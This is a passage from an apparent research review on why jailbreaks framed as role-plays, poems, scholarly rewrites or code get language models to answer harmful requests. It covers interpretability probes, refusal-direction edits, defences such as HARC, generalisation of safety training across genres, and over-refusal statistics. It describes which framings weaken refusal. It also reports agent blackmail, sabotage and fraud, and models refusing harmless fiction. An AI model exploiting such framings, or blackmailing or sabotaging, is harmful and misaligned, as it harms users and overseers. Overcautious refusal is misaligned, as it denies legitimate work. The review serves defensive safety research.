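To test whether the weaker contrast causes the harmful answers, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated what was missing at the start of the answer and added it back, leaving the text of the prompt unchanged. With the best settings, Llama refused every request it had previously answered in the role-plays. Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused between 71% and 100%, depending on the role-play. The edit raised Qwen3's refusal rate on AdvBench by 100 percentage points in the historical case study but by only 0.2 in the military briefing.

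Removing the contrast from plain prompts had the opposite effect. Llama and Qwen2.5 stopped refusing about 90% or more of the harmful requests they had previously refused. The best figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers tried many layers and strengths on the same requests they had used to compute the edits. The results still show that the states at the start of the answer can control refusal.

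It is less clear whether the edit restored a link between harm and refusal, because adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse almost anything. In a related experiment, the researchers moved each model's states towards their average when the scenario was absent, and tested these edits on requests they had not used to compute them. In role-plays without a persona, the edits cut harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points across the four models. But refusal of harmless requests rose by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma, so part of the edit's effect in those models was a general increase in refusal.

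A narrower edit avoided this problem. In Llama, the researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with their outputs for the same request without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56 percentage points on 258 requests, and refusal of harmless requests changed by less than half a percentage point. Editing random groups of heads had much less effect, unless the group included one of the same three. But because of the role-play, only 14% of the answers to harmless requests were useful even before the edit, and 57% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, so one can't tell whether the edit would leave good answers intact.

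### How the parts of a role-play combine

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested every combination of persona, scenario and closing instructions on three of the models. The rate of harmful answers was 14% for the request alone, 18–26% with one part added, 51–66% with two and 80% with all three.

This looks like the curve that the mixture formula predicts as cues for a genre accumulate. If each part multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor as it does alone, all three together would give a rate of only about 41%. That calculation is rough because it averages over models and requests with very different starting rates. Any process with a threshold would also produce such a curve. For example, each part might make the task more pressing until the task outweighed the harm. In the full experiment, which added Qwen3, the judge models marked about 16% of their labels as uncertain.

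### Acting out a scenario or analysing it

The three attention heads might respond to what a prompt asks the model to do with a scenario. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by writing pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they asked the model to explain how to carry out an activity or to analyse it. They used three wordings of each. Llama refused every request for instructions, but gave harmful answers to between 53% and 81% of the requests for analysis. Icaro Lab's scholarly rewrites also asked for analysis, so this difference may help explain why they worked so well.

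Copying the outputs of the three heads from the "carry out" prompts into the "analyse" prompts cut the rate of harmful answers by 44 to 59 points, while copying from random heads changed it by at most 3. This is consistent with the heads distinguishing acting from analysing. But copying outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis lowered the rate by 12.5 points in one case and raised it by 25 in another, so the heads' outputs must depend at least partly on wording.

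The test used only 32 requests, so the 12.5-point difference amounts to four requests. The researchers conclude that they did not find a stable distinction between acting and analysing. This is disappointing for the genre-shift hypothesis, because a component that reliably detected what kind of activity a text calls for, and affected refusal as a result, would have been good evidence for it.

### Verse and attention

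Unlike these role-plays, verse usually changes the wording of the harmful request. Sorokoletova and colleagues, whose comparison of poems and prose used Qwen3-14B, first tried to find out which features of verse matter. They took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests and changed one poetic device at a time, removing it from poems that got unsafe answers and adding it to prose that got safe ones. The devices included alliteration, old-fashioned vocabulary, metre, rhyme, stanza form and imagery.

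On average, adding or removing one poetic device changed whether the answer was safe in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme led the model to refuse 5 of 30 poems that it had answered, and adding rhyme led it to answer 7 of 30 prose requests that it had refused. In all seven, making the request rhyme had meant replacing words that often trigger refusals. One poem kept working as a jailbreak after the researchers removed several devices, and failed only when almost nothing poetic remained.

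The researchers then tested vocabulary directly by moving explicit harmful terms from the prose requests into the matching poems. This consistently changed the safety of the answers, but using fairly neutral words instead did not. They conclude that no single device is decisive, and that poems work by accumulating unusual features and losing alarming words.

The vocabulary result is a problem for the genre-shift hypothesis. Restoring explicit harmful terms to a poem tended to restore refusal, but under the hypothesis the model should still answer, because the text is still a poem. The result is easier to explain if the model misses the harm when those terms are absent. However, blunt technical terms may also make a text less like a poem, and 60 prompts on one model are limited evidence. In Chen and colleagues' study, engineering specifications bypassed refusal even with their risk words in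 place, so the finding for poems may not apply to technical documents.

In their main experiment, Sorokoletova and colleagues measured attention, which is how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. They recorded it for the first 50 tokens of each answer to about 2,400 harmful prompts, half of them poems. They reduced the measurements for each prompt to 72 averages, one for each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of text in the prompt, such as figurative language, punctuation and the harmful request itself.

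| What the probe had to tell apart | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Verse and prose | 98.5% | 50% |
| Safe and unsafe answers to prose | 67% | 50% |
| Safe and unsafe answers to verse | 66% | 53% |

More complex classifiers did no better at predicting safety. The researchers infer that failure to recognise verse is not why the model answers harmful poems, and that the attention patterns that distinguish verse from prose are largely separate from those that predict an unsafe answer.

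The 98.5% is less impressive than it looks because the poems were much longer than the prose, and the most useful cues were punctuation and small words such as articles and prepositions. A program that counted line breaks might do as well. The probe shows that the model processes verse differently from prose, but not that this difference affects refusal.

Attention to figurative and technical language was associated with safe answers to poems but unsafe answers to prose. Genre may therefore change which features of a prompt lead to refusal. But the probes are right only two-thirds of the time, so this idea needs further testing.

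Sorokoletova and colleagues go further and say that the effects of verse on processing are largely independent of harm detection. Their experiment cannot show this, because every prompt in it was harmful. The safe and unsafe labels describe only the model's answers, and a model may recognise harm and still answer. The study also examined only attention, and Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that much of the processing relevant to safety happens elsewhere in the network. To learn whether a model still recognises harm in verse, researchers could repeat the role-play study with matched pairs of harmful and harmless poems.

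### Jailbreaks that weaken the harm signal

Chua and colleagues compared three jailbreaks, and only the persona jailbreak left harm recognition intact. In Llama, requests reworded by an automated method registered as less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the reworded requests' resemblance to educational questions. That resemblance might also explain why models answered so many harmful requests phrased as a learner's questions.

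All the reworded requests in the analysis had succeeded, yet they still activated the refusal direction in Llama. If that direction controls refusal, the model should have refused. Perhaps refusal also depends on the harm signal, or on some of the other refusal directions. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are inconsistent. In one part of the study, the reworded requests have moderate to high levels of both signals, but in another, they push the harm signal below zero in both models.

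The harm signal returned during the first 32 tokens of the answer, and Chua and colleagues describe the model as knowing what it is producing. That may be too strong, because they measured this signal with a second harm direction, built from the difference between harmful and harmless answers, so harmful answers would be expected to register on it. The finding still suggests a practical defence, since a signal that appears during the answer could be used to stop it.

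### Training the two signals together

Chua and colleagues built this defence, which they call HARC. For a harmful prompt, their training adds a penalty whenever either signal is too weak:

penalty = max(0, target − harm signal) + max(0, target − refusal signal)

With an invented target of 0.5, a persona prompt with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 would receive no penalty for the harm signal and a penalty of 0.4 for the refusal signal. Training would therefore strengthen refusal without changing harm recognition. The method applies the same penalty while the model is answering. It applies the opposite penalty to harmless prompts, where neither signal should be active. It also trains the model on ordinary written refusals.

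The table compares HARC with standard refusal training, which used the same examples. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure | Original model | Standard training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: automated rewording | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Attack success: persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Attack success: stories within stories | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Attack success: requests as code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
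| Harmless requests refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

HARC's main advantage over standard training was that it made the model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests. On a second test of over-refusal, the HARC-trained model refused about as often as the original. Some of this advantage may come from another part of the method, which penalises the model for changing its behaviour on harmless prompts. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed.

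The results also test HARC's explanation of why these attacks work. If role-play and fiction succeed because the model recognises harm but no longer refuses, linking recognition to refusal should help most where the harm signal is still present. Defence against code attacks, which left the weakest signal, improved least, and the nested-story attack almost stopped working. But Chua and colleagues did not measure the harm signal for nested stories, so it is only a reasonable guess that the signal was present. The rewording attack is harder to explain this way, because it suppressed the harm signal in the prompt and HARC still stopped most of it.

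The method also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Attack success rates fell below 1% for every attack except code, which still succeeded 24% of the time, down from 69%. Someone who can retrain the model can undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples, which is a weakness for open models.

### One mechanism or several

Kirch and colleagues found that probes for one jailbreak method often failed on another, which is some evidence that jailbreaks work in different ways. The three signatures that Chua and colleagues found also suggest this. However, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* cites earlier work that linked jailbreaks to internal directions that transfer between attacks. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that role-plays written by a program left the same pattern as their own role-plays. The contrast was strong at the request (scores from 0.88 to 0.94) and weak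 at the start of the answer (0.05 to 0.09).

These findings may be compatible. Chua and colleagues saw the largest differences between attacks while the model was reading the prompt, and smaller ones once it was answering. Kirch and colleagues looked for features of prompts, which is where attacks differ most. Jailbreaks could therefore differ in how they get the model to start answering but still exploit the same tendency to continue an answer once it has begun.

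None of this work compares genres. A persona, a reworded question and a piece of code differ in many ways, and the four role-plays all had professional settings. To show that genres share a mechanism, researchers would need to measure the same signals for poems, screenplays and exam papers that contain the same requests.

Nearly all these experiments also used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a few used models of about 70 billion. Outside researchers cannot record the internal states of the leading closed models. Some of those models resist verse and scholarly rewrites far better, possibly because harm recognition and refusal are more closely linked inside them, but there is no public evidence on that explanation.

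### The search for a genre direction

Finding a direction in a model's internal states that represents genre and affects refusal would greatly strengthen the genre-shift hypothesis. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the closest candidate in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on jailbreak prompts, compared its internal states before and after, and split the change into directions. The largest direction predicted refusal and responded mostly to harmful subject matter. A smaller one responded to words that set up an imaginary or hypothetical case, and was associated with a weaker refusal signal in a later layer.

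This may be a direction for fiction, but the evidence is thin. The interpretation rests on a single prompt that the researchers wrote themselves, and they did not test the effect of removing only this direction. Its link to refusal was also fairly weak, at −0.11, compared with +0.52 for the main direction.

Removing another small direction, which responded to prompts that combined an imaginary scenario with a demand for an agreeable opening, took away the model's newly learned ability to refuse one kind of jailbreak but left its ability to refuse the others. Safety training had apparently taught the model to recognise that kind of prompt, which fits the coverage version well.

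As Pan and colleagues explain, the method finds only what safety training changed, so it would miss anything the model had already learned in pretraining. Under the genre-shift hypothesis, that should include what the model knows about genres.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) takes a more general approach. It treats every prompt as a goal combined with a framing, and tries to separate the two inside the model to detect disguised requests. "Framing" there means the whole manner of presentation, so it would group genre together with register, vocabulary and setting.

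Genre is difficult to isolate because changing it also changes the words. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell could train their role probes on identical text inside different tags, but a poem and a journal article need different words. A probe for genre may therefore pick up length, punctuation or vocabulary instead.

Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest looking for a direction that corresponds to a "poetic processing mode", then weakening it while the model reads harmful poems. A careful version of this test would compute the direction from harmless poems and harmless prose of the same length on the same subjects. Weakening it should make the model refuse more of the harmful poems if verse itself weakens refusal, but should make little difference if the cause is the poems' lack of alarming words. The researchers would also have to apply the edit to harmless poems, to check that it doesn't make the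 model refuse everything.

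## Whether safety training carries over from one genre to another

A developer who finds that a model answers harmful requests written as poems can train it to refuse them. If the model then also refuses harmful screenplays and exam papers that it never saw in training, it learned something general about harm from the poems. If it refuses only poems, the developer has to find and cover every other genre too. The coverage version of the genre-shift hypothesis predicts that the refusals will be mostly limited to poems. The unnoticed-harm explanation predicts that they will carry over, at least to genres that disguise harm in similar ways.

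### A test with genres left out

Researchers could write the same harmful requests in six genres, train a model to refuse them in three, and measure its attack success rate in the other three. The test requests should concern different harms from the training requests, so that the model can't succeed just by recognising a subject. The result can be expressed as a share:

carry-over = fall in attack success after training on other genres ÷ fall after training on the genre itself

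In a hypothetical example, harmful screenplay requests succeed 60% of the time. Safety training on these requests lowers the rate to 10%, while training on the same number of harmful poem requests lowers it to 40%. Poem training therefore reduces the rate by 20 points and screenplay training by 50, so the carry-over from poems to screenplays is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

Carry-over may be high only because any extra safety training makes a model more cautious, so a comparison model should be trained on the same number of extra refusals in plain chat. Carry-over would also be very high for a model that refuses everything, so the test needs to include harmless requests in all six genres.

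López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, show how serious the second problem can be. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political persuasion. The training seemed to carry over well to other topics, but it also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Refusals on political persuasion rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. On XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 74%.

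Nobody seems to have published a full test of whether safety training carries over from one genre to another. The closest experiments leave out a style of answer, a type of attack, or a setting such as agent work.

### Safety examples in a different style

Xiao and colleagues found that training a model on harmless requests for one form of writing makes it more willing to answer harmful requests for that form. To test what prevents this, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmless requests for a single style. In some runs they added a few safety examples, either in a mixture of ordinary styles or in the same style as the harmless requests. Fifty safety examples in the same style were enough to keep the model as safe as it was before fine-tuning.

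The table gives the change in attack success, in percentage points, for harmful requests in each style. The last column applies the carry-over formula to these results.

| Style requested | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Matching safety examples | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28 | −3 | −4 | 99% |
| Code | +36 | −2 | −8 | 85% |
| Legal document | +57 | +10 | −9 | 72% |
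| News story | +34 | +5 | −8 | 70% |
| Poem | +39 | +17 | −2 | 56% |
| Shakespearean English | +13 | −7 | −34 | 43% |

Ordinary safety examples protected the model almost completely against harmful requests for lists, but gave only about half the possible protection for the two literary styles. For poems, the share was 62% on a small Qwen model and 31% on Gemma 3 12B. These results support a moderate form of the coverage version, in which refusal carries over to other styles but becomes much weaker.

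Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the model had merely learned to react to a phrase. After training on harmless requests for lists, it became more willing to answer harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The effect was much smaller for harmful requests that shared only their opening words with the training requests. The model had apparently associated compliance with a kind of text, as the genre-shift hypothesis requires.

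Unlike the ideal test, the experiment repaired damage that fine-tuning had just caused, which may be easier than extending refusal to a genre for the first time. Users also asked for the styles, so the requests were still chat messages.

Xiao and colleagues also trained with safety examples in legal or news style and measured attack success across all six styles. They describe the result as robustness to unseen styles, but their average includes the training style, and the advantage over ordinary safety examples was only 0.6 percentage points.

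### Attacks missing from the training data

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety training against one method of attack carries over to others. A language model learned by trial and error to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama-3.1-8B would answer them. It started with no examples of jailbreaks and converged on fictional framings. The researchers then trained Llama to refuse the rewrites and tested it against five established attacks that were absent from its training. They scored its answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1. The average score fell 43%, from 0.48 to 0.27.

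When the researchers instead trained on examples from just one of the five established attacks, the average fell by 29%, even though it included the attack used in training. Training on broader examples therefore seems to carry over further. But the improvement was uneven. Scores for a persuasion attack fell by about half, while translating requests into less widely used languages worked almost as well as before on one test set and better on the other. Hand-written role-play prompts still succeeded 28% of the time.

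After training, the model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions and answered 96% of harmless questions about public figures' privacy. But it answered only two of 25 harmless requests (8%) set in a game or a story. Markasserithodi and colleagues regard this as a strength, because fictional framings are so common in real jailbreaks. They also concede that the model classifies requests by their framing and not by the user's intent. If so, the training reversed the effect of fiction on refusal instead of removing it.

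*AttentionSwitch* (2026), by Obidov, Yu and colleagues, gets better results with much less data, using only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. The method leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns to amplify or weaken about a fifth of its attention heads while the model reads the prompt. OpenChat-3.5, a small and fairly old model, went from rejecting 43% of harmful prompts to rejecting 92%, across nine types of attack, six of them absent from training. Its refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful hardly changed, going from 4.0% to 4.4%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same 30 examples raised rejection of harmful prompts to 85%, but that model answered only 0.4% of ordinary harmless requests.

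The adjustment to the attention heads may carry over so well because it uses harm recognition the model already has. That would fit the role-play experiments in which replacing the outputs of three heads restored many refusals. If so, poor carry-over would be partly due to the usual training methods. However, the nine attacks differ in technique, not genre, and the 92% includes the three types the researchers trained on.

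Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, are more pessimistic. They argue that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, only makes a model's existing behaviours more or less likely, so the ability to produce harmful content remains and an unfamiliar prompt can bring it out. They tested this on gpt-oss-20b with prompts that combined up to three familiar elements. One element alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm (14.3%). Pairs succeeded in two, three or five categories, and all three succeeded in five (71.4%).

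This is weak evidence for a general limit. The experiment used 70 prompts and one small model, and the researchers tested only one of the three elements by itself, so the other two might also have worked on their own. Combining attacks can also weaken them. In Luo and colleagues' study, adding verse to fan fiction made it less successful.

Shida and colleagues also argue that the number of combinations grows exponentially, so no training set can cover them all. That is true, but it is a problem only if learning to refuse the parts teaches a model little about refusing the combination. Finding out would require testing a model on combinations left out of its training.

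### From chats to agent tasks

An agent task differs from a chat much as one genre differs from another. It may contain emails, files and tool results, and there may be no user asking a question. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail by Claude 4 models largely to safety training done almost entirely in chats. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reportedly found a similar split, in which misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks after chat-style safety training.

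Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar agent scenarios in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
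| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats that advise users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on agent scenarios close to the test helped very little when the scenarios showed only the right action. Training on chats nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, although the chats looked quite different from the test, since a human faced the dilemma and there were no tools. The chats also did best on a broader assessment of alignment. The simple coverage version would predict that the agent scenarios should help most. The chat results are the strongest evidence so far that safety training can carry over from one kind of text to a very different one.

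Claude had rewritten the answers in these chats to fit Anthropic's constitution as closely as possible. Without that step misbehaviour was 19%, so the chat format was not enough by itself. The improvement seems to have come from the quality of the reasoning.

Format still mattered somewhat. In another experiment, the researchers kept the users' harmful requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and more varied standing instructions. Behaviour in the agent scenarios then improved faster during training. Slightly varying the context around a request may therefore help refusal carry over to other settings, and trying this with genres would take little effort.

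These experiments concern an agent's own misconduct, so they may not predict how a model responds to a harmful request written in verse. The problem also persists in agents. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Ways of reaching an unseen genre

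Developers have several remedies available, and each should teach the model something different.

| Remedy | What the model should learn | Likely effect in a genre missing from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals added genre by genre | To refuse harm in each listed genre | Small, unless a similar genre is on the list |
| Matched plain and disguised requests | To treat both versions alike | Moderate, if the model learns to ignore presentation in general |
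| Principles and reasons | Why some requests or actions are wrong | Large, if the reasons actually guide behaviour |
| Documents or stories added around pretraining | What to expect of an AI in many kinds of text | Uncertain |
| Checks on the answer | To notice harmful content as it appears | Large, if harmful answers look similar in every genre |

Adding refusals genre by genre is fairly practical. If 50 examples per genre were enough, as they were in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the 24 formats into which Wettig and colleagues sorted web text would need only 1,200 examples. Covering every pair of formats would take 13,800, and every set of three about 101,000. By comparison, WildJailbreak, a public dataset for safety training, has 262,000. Covering at least the single genres would be worthwhile even if the model learned nothing general from them.

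A developer who worked through a list of genres could miss harmful texts that are unusual but fit none of them. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that literary jailbreaks don't need to follow the conventions of poetry or any other genre.

Safety training that focuses too much on unusual requests may also fail to carry over to plain ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a small safety dataset by choosing prompts that activated as many safety-related features inside a model as possible. Without a correction for length, this method favoured long prompts, many of them jailbreaks. Training on the uncorrected dataset gave better protection against jailbreaks but worse protection against simple harmful questions.

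Training on matched requests addresses the difference between genres more directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) starts with harmful requests that a model refuses when they are plain but answers when they are disguised. This produced between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. A version for genres could pair plain requests with the same requests written as poems, data sheets and screenplays, then test the model on diaries and exam papers. It would also have to include harmless pairs, or the model might learn to refuse anything unusual.

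Teaching principles and reasons works best across a large change of setting, as the advice chats show. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their written principles after pretraining but before fine-tuning. Two models could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning, depending on which principles the documents described. If this also works for refusal, documents explaining that a harmful request is still harmful in verse might help a model learn from refusals in ordinary chat to refuse such requests too, though nobody appears to have tried this.

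It is less clear how much it helps to simply show a model examples of well-behaved AIs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, in which an AI chooses the right action. It trained another copy on documents in which the AI chooses the wrong one. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. In chat tests they usually scored about the same, though the copy trained on bad behaviour did better in one. In agent tests, neither differed much on average from a model trained without the extra documents.

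This result seems to contradict Anthropic's success with stories and documents. But blackmail, one of Anthropic's main measures, was an exception in OpenAI's chat tests. The model trained on good behaviour did better on it than the one trained on bad behaviour. The training also differed. Anthropic's documents explained the principles in its constitution, and many of its stories included the reasons for a character's choices. OpenAI used a fixed set of scenarios and left out later safety training to isolate their effect. Together, the results suggest that pretraining-style documents can change behaviour in some situations, but they give no reason to expect that training on stories about virtuous AIs will make a model refuse harmful poems.

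A developer can also focus safety training on the model's answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes training based on whether the output is safe instead of training the model to refuse certain inputs. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5 Thinking, while the earlier o3 had refusal training. There is good reason to expect the approach to help with genre, because a usable answer to a question about a poison must contain much the same information whether the question is written as a sonnet or a lab report. HARC, the method that trained harm recognition and refusal together, also made use of the answering stage, when the model's internal signal of harm returned.

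Harmful content might be harder to recognise in some genres. Judge models missed harmful answers in prose more often than in code, and they missed many in fan fiction. A separate output filter could have the same weakness, so its makers should test it on stories and poems as well as on plain instructions.

### When genre should change the answer

Novelists write about murder, historians study propaganda, and chemistry teachers set questions about explosives. A request's genre is also evidence of who is asking. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot directly how burglars get past a certain lock, and 100 of them are burglars. Another 1,000 ask for a burglary scene, and five of them are burglars. Refusing every request for a scene would stop those five but also turn away 995 writers.

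This evidence disappears once criminals learn that the model answers requests for scenes. If the 100 burglars who used to ask directly start asking for scenes too, 105 of the 1,100 people asking for scenes are burglars. That is about 9.5%, almost the same as the original 10% among people asking directly. Genre can therefore be a poor defence against anyone who knows how the model behaves, even if it is a good guide to the intentions of ordinary users.

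A sensible response is to let genre affect the subject, tone and viewpoint of an answer, but not whether it contains seriously dangerous details. OpenAI's published rules roughly follow this approach. When OpenAI revised them in February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorsed people's freedom to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions", but the same rules also require models to avoid facilitating harm. The October 2025 limit on detailed weapons instructions is consistent with this approach because it applies even to informational questions.

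If models apply the same limit on dangerous detail to every genre, they will probably have to refuse, or give incomplete answers, more often in technical genres than in fiction. A burglary scene can be tense without explaining how to defeat the lock, so leaving out the method rarely spoils the story. Readers of a textbook or journal article often need accurate detail, and a deliberately vague answer to a chemistry question may be useless to the student.

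This also complicates the test with genres left out. The test should include requests for which the right answer depends on the genre, as well as requests that are harmful in every genre and requests that are harmless in every genre. For example, a racist character's monologue may be acceptable in a play but not as a leaflet. A model trained with matched pairs could do badly on such requests, because the training rewards it for ignoring genre. A model that had learned the reasons for its rules should do better.

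### Refusing too much

Current figures on over-refusal should be read with caution because of the tests used. Li, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model without assistant training, on several safety datasets and tested it on five sets of harmless requests. Among the training datasets, both versions of TRIDENT contain only harmful requests, while WildJailbreak and the team's own dataset, Less is Safer, also include harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse.

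| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused, five tests | XSTest alone | FalseReject alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.8% | 40.4% | 41.2% | 33.8% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 3.9% | 37.4% | 43.2% | 29.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.1% | 28.5% | 6.0% | 56.3% |
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 9.7% | 15.9% | 18.8% | 8.9% |

Training only on harmful requests produced the fewest unsafe answers but made the model refuse well over a third of harmless requests. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced these refusals but made the model somewhat less safe. The rate of over-refusal also depends heavily on the test. After training on WildJailbreak, the model refused 6% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 56% of those in FalseReject, so a single over-refusal score is not very informative. Less is Safer was designed partly on the same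 principles as FalseReject, which may have improved its result on that test.

These averages don't show whether the refusals fell mainly on one genre. The model in *CHASE* refused 92% of harmless requests about games and stories but no ordinary instructions, so a test of only ordinary instructions would have missed these refusals. Researchers who train models to resist poems or scholarly texts should report refusals of harmless poems and scholarly texts separately.

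The wording of the training refusals matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on a standard refusal followed by a reason with models trained on the reason alone. The models trained on reasons alone answered more of the requests that looked harmful but weren't. Using 15 different wordings for the refusal helped somewhat, but not as much as leaving it out. Models may too easily learn to associate a stock phrase with superficial features of a request, while a reason at least has to mention what is wrong with the request. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that models learn more from good reasons than from good actions alone.

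### Differences between companies

Some companies' models resist harmful requests in unusual genres much better than others. On the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, rewriting plain requests in scholarly and literary forms raised the rate of unsafe answers by 14 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 72.5 for Moonshot AI's. Differences between companies were similarly large for requests written in verse. These companies presumably pretrain on much of the same literature, so learning from it does not make a wide safety gap between plain and disguised requests inevitable.

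That doesn't show how Anthropic narrowed the gap. Its models may have learned principles that apply in any genre, which would fit its research on teaching reasons. They may also have trained on more unusual requests, or be more suspicious of strange prompts in general. The benchmark can't rule out general suspicion because it contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused every theological debate would do very well on it.

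Within companies, safety training seems to cover some genres better than others rather than giving models a general ability to recognize harmful requests in any genre. OpenAI's models resisted machine-written poems far better than scholarly rewrites, and Claude models resisted the same poems far better than folk-tale prompts. Conflicting goals could explain part of these differences, since the scholarly and folk-tale prompts also set a separate task and the poems did not.

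For its work on safe completions, OpenAI built two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but trained one to refuse and the other to keep its output safe. Giving both models harmful and harmless requests in genres absent from their safety data would show whether the training method affects carry-over between genres. Comparing models from different companies would not show this, because the companies differ in data, methods, filters and model sizes all at once.
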